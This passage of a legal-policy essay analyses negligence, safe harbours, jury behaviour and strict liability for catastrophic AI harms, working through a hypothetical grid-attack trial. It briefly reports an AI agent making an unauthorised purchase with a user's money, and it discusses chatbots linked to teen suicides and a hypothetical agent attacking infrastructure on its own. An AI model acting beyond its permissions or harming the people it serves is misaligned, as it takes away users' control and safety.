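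A legislature that expects developers to take too little care could write a stricter duty. Calfee and Craswell find that tightening the official standard usually makes people more careful, though by less than the change in the standard. On that reasoning, SB 1047's move from reasonable assurance to reasonable care would have reduced developers' precautions somewhat. But Calfee and Craswell admit that little is known about how a change in wording affects jury decisions, and Schwartz found almost no evidence of how often courts make mistakes or how people respond to those mistakes.

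### What other developers do

The easiest way to guess what a court will require is to look at what other companies do. A developer that leaves out a test all its rivals run will find it hard to argue that the test was impractical. Matching its rivals is a weaker defence, and it failed for the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Judge Hand's cases.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers. If the tugs' masters had heard the forecasts, they would probably have taken shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a reliable set was cheap and a whole industry could be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are so necessary that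 "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

This protects the public when a whole industry is careless, but it also means that an AI developer cannot rely on copying its competitors to avoid liability. Anyone could buy a radio, and its benefit was easy to understand. A court would find it harder to decide that every AI company should have used a safeguard that researchers were still arguing about.

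Doctors get more protection from custom, because courts usually judge them by accepted professional practice. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) proposes a similar professional standard for AI developers. It would make the law more predictable once the profession agreed on its practices. The drawback is that developers would largely set their own standard, and the few companies at the frontier would all benefit from keeping it inexpensive to meet. If they all underestimate the danger, a court that defers to them will make the same mistake.

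### Frameworks, standards and principles

Industry custom is useful only if people can see it. Haykel argues that if companies published their safety methods, developers could compare themselves with one another and courts would have something concrete to measure care against. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks. Publishing has a drawback for developers, because any promise they make can become evidence against them.

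Haykel would go further and let legislatures shift the burden of proof. If a victim showed that the harm resulted from a departure from industry best practice or published, peer-reviewed methods, the court would presume the developer liable. To rebut that presumption, the developer would have to disprove the departure or, where no standard applied, show that it had used reasonable safeguards. This would make documented methods much more important, but it might make companies reluctant to describe an expensive precaution as best practice.

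Official standards are more independent, but so far they leave most of the judgment to the company. Choi stresses that the best-known US example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary, leaves much undetermined and is not a checklist. SB 1047 would have required developers to "consider" guidance from NIST and similar bodies, which Mowshowitz calls a weak requirement. A more precise standard would give developers more certainty, but its drafters would have to decide how much testing is enough and keep revising that decision as models changed.

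The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, is writing "principles" for AI liability rather than a Restatement. Judges often rely on its Restatements, which summarise the rules that courts have developed. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Mark Geistfeld, who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, as saying in 2024 that there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so it could help in a case about a pathogen but would leave out many purely financial losses from a cyberattack.

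The American Law Institute approved its project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. According to *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the participants include judges, lawyers for injured people, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Mark Geistfeld, the project's reporter, has discussed testing, monitoring and guardrails as parts of reasonable care. *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, published by the law firm Ballard Spahr in May 2026, reported that the project was still in development but that early drafts were already influencing legal debate. The institute scheduled a meeting on a further draft for 26 June. Courts will probably hear important cases before the final version appears.

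Even then, the principles will bind only courts that adopt them. They could help a judge decide whether a developer should have tested for a danger, or who should pay when several companies contributed to the harm. They would also give the developer a better idea of what a court would ask. But they cannot supply the probability of a catastrophe, which matters most, so the developer would still have to guess it.

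### Safe harbours

A safe harbour offers the most certainty, because it protects companies that meet its conditions from some or all liability. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, help explain the appeal. A company gains nothing by far exceeding a legal requirement, but a serious violation brings a larger penalty than a slight one. More uncertainty therefore tends to raise the company's expected penalties, and large companies will often accept less favourable rules if they are clear. The public may benefit too, since *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that companies tend to comply more fully when uncertainty is reduced.

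Haykel explains that California's SB 813, as it stood in May 2025, would let the state's Attorney General license private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would require a rigorous audit of how the developer reduced serious risks, including catastrophic ones. A certified developer could use the certificate as a defence if someone later sued it in California for personal injury or property damage.

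The certifier would then have to make the judgment that the legislature had avoided. Suppose it gives full protection to companies that reach one of the three levels of care in the table:

- **If it requires $10 million of care,** companies gladly accept, and society is left with an expected loss of $40 million and no right to compensation.
- **If it requires $20 million,** companies accept under either set of courts, because their cheapest alternative costs at least $22 million.
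- **If it requires $25 million,** companies that face strict courts accept and spend too much. Those that face lenient courts refuse and spend $10 million.

The middle requirement is clearly best, but the certifier must estimate how likely an accident is at each level of care to identify it. The engineer from the earlier example, who thinks an accident extremely unlikely, would issue a certificate without the $20 million safeguard, while the critic would require it. A certifier now has to settle their dispute before any accident, instead of a court settling it after one, and the certifier's answer applies to every developer it approves.

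Haykel warns that certifiers may also have a reason to favour developers, because they would need them as clients and could compete by being lenient. The Attorney General could withdraw a bad certifier's licence, but might lack the expertise to recognise that its methods were out of date. Developers do not always judge their own safeguards well either. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though the company had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases and cleared the agent for limited release. Haykel asks whether legislators should protect developers from liability while the science of reliability is still immature.

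Under the federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, a licensed professional using an AI system, such as a doctor or engineer, would decide whether to rely on it and bear the legal responsibility. The developer would be protected from liability for the system's errors in such use if it published detailed documentation of the system's training data, limitations and known ways of failing, and did not act recklessly or fraudulently. Nobody would have to certify that the system was safe enough. Relying on the user's judgment may work for a doctor checking a diagnosis, but no single user can judge whether a model could help cause a pandemic.

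States have also tried weaker forms of protection. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It presumed that developers who met its documentation duties had taken that care, though the state could still try to prove otherwise. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects some companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, provided they substantially comply with NIST's guidance or another recognised framework. This gives legal force to documents designed to be voluntary and flexible.

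For catastrophic risks, a presumption like Colorado's is safer than complete immunity. A certificate could count as evidence of reasonable care, but a victim could still win by proving that the developer knew of a danger the certifier missed. The certificate should also lapse when the developer gives the model a significant new capability. Developers would get less certainty than SB 813 offered, but courts could reject the certifier's estimate of the risk.

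## Trying the case after a catastrophe

Suppose California had passed a duty of care like SB 1047's, and a developer released a model without the $20 million safeguard from the earlier example. A year later, in January, a criminal uses the model to shut down a power grid. Sixty people die, and losses reach $10 billion. The victims' families sue the developer for negligence, and the state's Attorney General sues it under the statute. The engineer who put the chance of such an accident at one in a million testifies for the developer, and the critic who put it at one in a hundred testifies for the families. The court has to decide which of them a reasonable company would have believed, or decide the case without choosing between them.

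### Judge or jury

A jury would hear the families' case. California's constitution preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of lawsuit where it existed in 1850, including claims for damages over careless injuries. Nine of the twelve jurors have to agree to reach a verdict. The judge decides whether the developer owed the victims a duty of care and which evidence the jurors hear.

It is less clear whether a judge or a jury would decide the Attorney General's case. The closest precedent concerns a company that charged borrowers to help them pay off their loans early. In 2015 the district attorneys of four counties sued it over advertising they considered misleading. They asked for an injunction, refunds for customers and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the company demanded a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020)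 held that a judge should try the case. She reasoned that the two consumer laws were very broad, and that legislators had wanted experienced judges to apply them flexibly, as courts traditionally do when asked for an injunction. But she limited the ruling to those two laws and gave no opinion on others that combine injunctions with penalties.

SB 1047 combined them too, and its standard was also broad, which favours trial by a judge. But it let the Attorney General recover damages, the usual remedy in jury cases, and juries have long experience of applying reasonable care. A court would probably give the damages claim to a jury. Even then, when a case includes both damages and an injunction, California judges often decide the injunction first, and their findings can bind the jury. A judge might therefore decide how dangerous the model was before a jury considered it.

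Federal courts follow a different rule. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a defendant facing civil penalties can have a jury decide liability, but the judge sets the amount. Cantil-Sakauye explained that this rule does not apply in state courts, and that California's legislature can extend the right to a jury but cannot remove it where the state constitution guarantees it. A drafter who wants jurors to hear the Attorney General's case should therefore say so in the statute. The statute could instead assign the case to a judge, but a court might not allow that.

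### Foreseeability and breach

The judge would consider foreseeability in general terms when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver stopped beside a California freeway to eat, and a man died when his pickup left the road and hit the trailer. The California Supreme Court asked whether stopping beside a freeway makes that kind of collision more likely, and did not require the driver to have foreseen that particular crash. Under this approach, a judge would probably find that the AI developer owed a duty, since developers themselves test whether their models can help with cyberattacks.

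The jury must then decide the harder question of whether a reasonable company would have bought the safeguard. The families' lawyers would probably look first for a test that the developer had promised and skipped, a safeguard that every rival used, or a warning that managers ignored. With evidence like that, jurors can find the developer careless without choosing between the engineer and the critic. The disputed probability of an attack becomes decisive if the developer kept its promises, matched its rivals and rejected the safeguard because it did not seem worth $20 million.

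### Causation through a criminal user

The families also have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, even though a criminal chose to attack the grid. Another person's misconduct does not automatically end a company's liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was the danger its contest had created.

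The developer would rely on *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver on a FaceTime video call hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple had patented a way of locking phones for drivers but never installed it. A California appeals court rejected the claim before trial, partly because it found the link between the phone's design and the crash too remote. The families in the grid case could answer that the phone only distracted the driver, while the model gave the attacker the means to attack.

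The plaintiffs would still have to show that the attacker needed the model. Suppose tests show that the model raises a skilled attacker's chance of success from 3% to 5%. Three of every five successful attacks made with its help would then have succeeded anyway, so the chance that this attack depended on the model is only 40%. A civil plaintiff normally needs more than 50%. Yet the two-point increase adds $200 million in expected loss per attempted attack, which could easily justify the safeguard. A developer can therefore be careless and still win, unless the plaintiffs can use records of what the attacker asked the model to prove that its help was essential.

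If the families win, the jury divides the blame between the developer and the criminal. Under California law, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for losses such as companionship, but may have to pay all the financial losses if the others can't. Suppose a family has lost $3 million in income and support, and the jury awards another $5 million for the loss of a parent. A developer that is 20% to blame could have to pay the full $3 million plus 20% of the $5 million, or $4 million in total, because the criminal is unlikely to have any money.

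### An agent that acts by itself

Under AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its AI agent attacked the grid without being told to. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers far more than frontier models. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

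The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a response to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm. The law does not make developers strictly liable. Victims still have to prove a lack of ordinary care, the existing standard the California Legislature (2025) cited in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

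Under California's AB 316, the developer's lawyer could not argue that the agent was responsible instead of the company. But the engineer could still testify that nobody could have expected the agent to attack a power grid. That testimony depends on how likely the behaviour seemed beforehand, and AB 316 does not settle the dispute about that risk. Organisations whose systems were entered by AI agents in 2026 may be among the first to use the statute, if they sue in California.

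### Screening the experts

Jurors might never hear the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-hundred estimates, because a judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough. The federal test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone had tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method was wrong and whether specialists generally accepted it. In December 2023, an amendment to the federal rules made explicit that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the test.

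California has its own version, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, had earned about $100,000 in profit in 1998. It claimed that it had lost between $200 million and more than $1 billion in future profits because the university failed to carry out a clinical trial properly. Its expert compared it with the industry's largest companies and left jurors to decide how innovative it was. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony as speculation. It also warned judges not to choose between experts merely because one seemed more persuasive.

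The highest figure in Sargon was about five times the lowest, while the critic's estimate is 10,000 times the engineer's. If either witness offered a number based only on years of experience, a judge would have good reason to exclude it.

An expert would do better to build the estimate from parts that the other side can check. Suppose the critic finds evidence of two serious attempts to attack the grid each year, estimates that one attacker in ten would use this model, and relies on tests showing that it adds two percentage points to the chance of success. The model then adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. The break-even figure for a safeguard that removes this danger for one year is 0.2%, so the developer should have bought it. But if jurors halve each of the three inputs, the added risk falls to 0.05 percentage points and the developer wins. Jurors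 can examine each input, although modest disagreements about them can still reverse the result.

### When no accident record exists

A judge might exclude both probabilities because nobody has seen enough comparable disasters to test them. The families could still win with evidence that the developer broke promises or ignored warnings. They could also win by showing that it left out a safeguard that would have cost almost nothing, since even the engineer's estimate might justify that safeguard.

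For an expensive safeguard, however, the burden of proof could decide the case. The families have to show that a reasonable company would have bought it, and without an admissible estimate of the risk they may have too little evidence. If the judge dismisses the claim for that reason, the effect is the same as if the court had found the risk to be below 0.2%, even though the court never decided the probability that the legislature had left to it.

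A company's own statements are generally admissible against it. If the developer's files show that one of its researchers had put the risk at 1%, jurors might hear that estimate even if the judge would have excluded the same guess from an outside expert.

### What one accident does to the estimates

The blackout is evidence about the risk. Suppose that before any release, an observer has no reason to prefer either witness and gives equal weight to a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe per release. The table shows how the weight on the higher figure should change, assuming releases are independent and equally risky.

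| What happens | Weight on one in a hundred |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One release, which causes a catastrophe | 99.99% |
| 100 safe releases | About 27% |
| 100 safe releases, then a catastrophe | 99.97% |

One catastrophe almost settles whether the risk is high, as in the earlier calculation, but each safe release is only weak evidence that it is low. If the risk is one in a hundred per release, developers still have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 releases without a disaster.

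The jury should use the weight from before the blackout, not the 99.99%. A company that gave the two estimates equal weight would have put the chance of disaster at about 0.5% and the expected loss at $50 million, enough to require the $20 million safeguard. After 100 safe releases, the estimate would have been about 0.27% and the expected loss $27 million, so the safeguard would still have been worth buying. The risk would have fallen below the break-even point after about 138 safe releases.

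A company with good reasons to be 99% confident that the engineer was right could have skipped the safeguard from the beginning. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight the critic's view deserved at the time.

Releases that cause no harm also never reach a court. If 500 releases left out a similar safeguard and one caused a disaster, only that one would go before a jury. The developer's lawyers could try to tell jurors about the other 499, but the judge would have to decide whether those releases were similar enough to be relevant.

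### Experiments on hindsight

Jurors have to ignore what they know about the outcome when they judge how likely it was, and experiments suggest they struggle to do this. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked 76 Stanford undergraduates about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

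All the students watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording in which six witnesses discussed the risk. Twenty-five students played members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 played jurors, who learned that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery. While 24% of the planners wanted the operator, 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not having one. For about half the jurors, the judge in the recording warned against hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, with 56% of that group finding the city liable, compared with 58% of the other jurors.

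Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, ran a similar comparison with 277 citizens and 95 state judges. Participants considered a case in which a regulator had ordered a railway to stop running freight trains until it improved a section of track. Some decided, before any accident, whether to lift the order. Others were told that a train had crashed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages.

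| Participants | Decided against the defendant before an accident | Decided against the defendant after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Students, drawbridge | 24% | 57% |
| Citizens, railway | 33% | 67% |
| Judges, railway | 15% | 25% |

The judges seem much less vulnerable to hindsight than the citizens, but their estimates of the chance of a serious accident also nearly doubled once they knew about the crash. Hastie and Viscusi suggest that the two groups differed partly in how they applied the law. The judges had signed up for a course in law and economics, so they may not be typical. The legal scholar Richard Lempert rejected Hastie and Viscusi's claims about juries as wrong or unsupported by their evidence. He thought judges and jurors showed roughly similar hindsight bias after allowing for differences in method.

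Neither experiment reproduces a trial. Participants decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and discussion may reduce hindsight bias. The students received no instruction about the burden of proof, and the railway experiment compared two different decisions, a regulatory order and punitive damages. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* also distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that someone who caused an accident was careless. Because of outcome bias, a juror could estimate the risk correctly and still blame the company because people died.

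The drawbridge also had a partial accident record. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. Jurors in the grid case would have no such figure, so the blackout might influence them more.

The students also favored round figures, especially 5% and 15%. A juror who estimated the risk at 5% would clear the city, whose break-even point was 10%, but find against the AI developer, whose break-even point is 0.2%. For the developer, a 5% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million. Even a juror with no hindsight bias could therefore choose 5% simply because it sounds like a small risk, and so find for the families.

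Kamin and Rachlinski discuss hiding the outcome from jurors until they have judged the defendant's conduct, but this would not work for a national blackout, which jurors would already know about. A more practical suggestion is a detailed verdict form on which jurors must write down other ways events could have gone. In an AI case, they could also have to choose between probability ranges such as "below 1 in 100,000" and "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100", which would make them think about very small probabilities.

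### Small risks of very large losses

One of Viscusi's experiments, described in Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), comes closer to an AI catastrophe. Viscusi asked participants about an airline that had declined to spend $2,000 repairing a cargo door. Each participant read one of four versions of the case, all with an expected loss of $1,500.

| Chance of an accident | Loss if it happened |
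|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $15,000 of property |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million of property |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million, including 29 deaths |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion, including 290 deaths |

Under the Hand formula, the airline was not negligent in any version, so it should not have owed punitive damages either. Yet 84% of the citizens wanted to award them. The share was 74% to 78% when the accident damaged only property, and 95% or 96% when it killed people. About 30% of a group of roughly 90 judges also wanted to award them, but 69% did in the one-in-a-million case with 290 deaths.

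*Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi 2000) found that citizens made particularly large errors about unlikely accidents with very large losses. Judges would not necessarily solve this problem. A separate Viscusi study, *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, reported that judges avoided many of the jurors' mistakes but still made systematic errors about such accidents. Viscusi recommended giving judges help from expert risk analysts.

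Feigenson questions whether the jurors were wrong. The repair cost only $500 more than the expected loss, and a juror might reasonably think that a company should pay somewhat more than that to protect lives. Negligence law allows jurors to apply such values. A third of the judges also departed from the formula, which suggests that its answer was less obvious than Viscusi believed.

The objection has less force when the gap is large. In the railway experiment, the repairs cost $2.3 million. One group of citizens learned that the accident had caused $24 million of damage, and another that it had caused only $240,000. In the second case, even if the accident had been certain, preventing it would have saved only about a tenth of what the repairs cost. Yet 66% of the second group ruled against the railway, compared with 68% of the first.

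These results suggest that sixty deaths would influence a jury in the grid case more than the engineer's calculation. They cannot show how often real juries would make that mistake. The cargo-door participants received reliable estimates of the risk, whereas jurors in the grid case would hear two experts whose estimates differed by a factor of 10,000. The experiment also concerned punitive damages, which real juries seldom award. Feigenson cites a study of four counties between 1985 and 1994 in which juries awarded them in only 2% to 7% of the civil cases they decided. Exxon partly funded the railway study and some of Viscusi's related research, so it makes sense to look for replications, although Feigenson accepts most of the basic findings.

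### The developer's own calculations

A careful developer would have written down its reasons for rejecting the $20 million safeguard. Those records might help it, but car companies have lost enormous verdicts after lawyers showed jurors similar calculations.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of Patricia Anderson, who was severely burned along with her four children and a friend when a speeding drunk driver hit her Chevrolet from behind. Their lawyers showed that General Motors could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 per car. A company memo had valued the lives that better protection would save at about $2.40 per car. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, even though the drunk driver had caused the crash.

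Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that GM's real mistake was valuing each life at only about $200,000, based on what courts awarded bereaved families. Economists at the time used about $7 million, derived from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. At that value, moving the tank would have been worth $77 per car, nine times its cost.

Chrysler had a similar experience after the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash and a six-year-old boy died. Viscusi reports in *Corporate risk analysis* that a better latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for new tools. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which a federal appeals court later overturned.

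Viscusi gave almost 700 citizens versions of a case about a car's electrical system to test whether a better calculation would protect a company. In the version he used for the main comparison, the company chose not to spend $40 million to prevent ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No calculation | 85% | $1 million |
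| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount of a court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the government did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did a calculation, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Did a calculation and explained how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on life received the largest punishment. Viscusi thinks jurors treated its $3 million figure as an amount their award should exceed. A company fared best when it explained that it had used the same method to choose other safety features. An AI developer should therefore keep records of the safeguards it adopted as well as those it rejected.

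The experiment may exaggerate the danger of keeping such records. Participants learned that the company had fixed the design after the case, and a California judge would normally keep evidence of this from a jury deciding whether the company had been negligent. Participants might also have been right to object to the decision, because the repair was clearly worth making at $9.1 million per life, the value the US Department of Transportation was using by 2015.

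A newer study of doctors' use of AI is consistent with this. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the problem. Jurors might similarly punish an AI developer more harshly for overriding a warning from its own tests than for running no tests.

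Viscusi would counter this incentive with a safe harbour for risk calculations. A company that used the government's methods and the government's value for a life could show its analysis to the jury, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it. This would work less well for AI because the government publishes a value for a life but no probability of an AI catastrophe. A developer could therefore meet the conditions using the engineer's figure of one in a million. A legislature that adopted the idea should protect only analyses that report the full range of staff estimates and test results.

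### Asking a court before the disaster

Judging the risk beforehand would avoid hindsight bias, but courts have rarely agreed to do it. In 2008, a retired radiation safety officer and a Spanish science writer sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the border between France and Switzerland. They feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* lists CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, and the US Department of Energy among the defendants. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported that Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal and held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue.

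In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint about the collider. It held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse the complainant from explaining coherently how it could happen, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. A plaintiff trying to stop the release of an AI model could probably give a clearer explanation, since developers' own tests measure some of the dangers.

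In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) wrote up the dispute as if a court had to decide it, and expected similar cases about other technologies, including AI. He noted that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in a physics career or in their own survival. AI experts have comparable interests, because many work for developers or for groups that campaign against them. Johnson also argued that the cost-benefit formula fails if a court treats the loss of the planet as infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify stopping the experiment.

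Johnson did not want courts to accept every such request. Physics World reported that he recognised the danger of "frivolous objectors" and did not aim to shut down the collider. He proposed that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety estimate:

- whether the theory it relies on could be wrong
- whether the scientists could have made mistakes in their work
- whether they were too ready to believe reassuring results
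- whether money, careers or loyalty could have influenced them

These questions would work well in the grid case. Jurors may not be able to tell whether the one-in-a-million estimate was correct, but they can find out who produced it, whether that person's bonus depended on the release, and whether anyone independent checked it. The answers concern the company's conduct, which is what negligence law judges. The questions would not help much if a developer had investigated honestly and thoroughly and reached a low estimate that the critic disputed. The families should probably lose that case, because they would have shown that experts disagreed, not that the developer was careless.

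### What the chatbot cases can settle

Negligence claims against AI developers over chatbots have already reached the courts. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including negligence. Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Garcia's lawsuit and others were settled in January 2026.

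In the *Raine* case in California, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and blamed his misuse of the product. Because this kind of defence concerns causation and foreseeability, AB 316 allows it. A ruling on the defence could help the families in the grid case, who would also have to trace the harm to the developer through another person's deliberate act.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their cases may show which questions judges decide and which they leave to juries when a state sues an AI developer, and how much internal testing data the state can obtain.

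None of these lawsuits requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A jury can use figures like these to judge how much testing and monitoring a careful company would have paid for. The jury in the grid case would have to judge that from what the engineer and the critic said and from a single blackout.

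## Replacing or adding to reasonable care: strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

A court cannot collect $1 trillion in damages from a developer that has only $50 billion. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. A company that could never pay for the whole loss from an accident has less reason to prevent it. Strict liability, larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance are all meant to make developers bear more of the risk they create, though strict liability does little about the problem of developers that cannot pay.

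### Losses larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how much care companies take when they cannot pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would remove the risk of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. Under the Hand formula, a reasonable company buys the safeguard if the chance of the accident is above 0.002%. But a company with $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so the safeguard saves it money only if the chance is above 0.04%, 20 times as high.

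Even if everyone agreed that the chance was 0.01%, the company would still save money by leaving out the safeguard. The expected loss would be $100 million and the law would clearly require the safeguard, but the company's own expected loss would be only $5 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability worsens the incentives of a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it does have a reason, because a jury might decide that the safer release was careful enough and award nothing.

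He also gives figures for a developer with $5 billion and a possible disaster that would cost $200 billion. The last four columns of the table follow from those figures.

| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to developer, strict liability | Cost to developer, court requires "advanced" | Cost to developer, court requires "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
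| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. If a court would instead require the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer buys that one, because it would then owe nothing after a disaster. This supports Ramakrishnan. But a court applying the Hand formula would require the comprehensive regime, because the last $150 million spent on it prevents $800 million of expected loss. The developer would then choose the basic regime, which would cost it $60 million rather than the $200 million needed to comply. The developer would therefore take more care if the court required only the advanced regime.

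Shavell had reached the same general result. Negligence works for somewhat poorer companies than strict liability does, but it also fails when a company has too little to lose. With these four options, a developer buys the comprehensive regime only if it has at least $30 billion at stake under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking can reverse when care costs money rather than effort. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that expects to be liable however careful it is. The effect should be tiny for rare disasters. A 0.1% chance of bankruptcy lowers the effective cost of $200 million in precautions by only about $200,000.

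### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Someone whose dynamite blasts rubble into a passer-by, or whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, has to pay for the harm even if they were careful. Weil uses these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* to explain the rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. He wants courts or legislatures to apply that rule to advanced AI systems whose capabilities are unpredictable and whose behaviour developers cannot fully control. A jury would not have to decide whether the developer should have used a particular safeguard.

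One of his reasons is that courts in negligence cases judge how people carry out an activity and seldom whether they should do it at all. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he points out that a court will ask whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or why someone carrying nothing was driving an SUV. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to rule that a company should have built a different kind of AI.

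Ramakrishnan thinks this comparison fails. People accept unnecessary car journeys but not the release of a system that might behave dangerously, and courts have held that selling a product can itself be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, for example, includes the claim that it tested the model thoroughly.

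Strict liability would also spare victims from proving that a specific omission caused the harm. If a developer skips a month of testing, a plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the testing would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not go back to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard, because nobody had seen the sailor for more than five hours. Nobody could know whether a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, with no carelessness to hold against the developer, judges might demand stronger evidence of causation.

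Strict liability, like reasonable-care liability, requires victims to prove that the model caused the harm, so it would not have helped the families in the grid case show that the attacker needed the model.

The disputed probability matters here too. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil explains in the interview that a judge decides this, not a jury. The judge needs only a rough estimate of the probability, but could reasonably call the risk highly significant using the critic's figure and insignificant using the engineer's.

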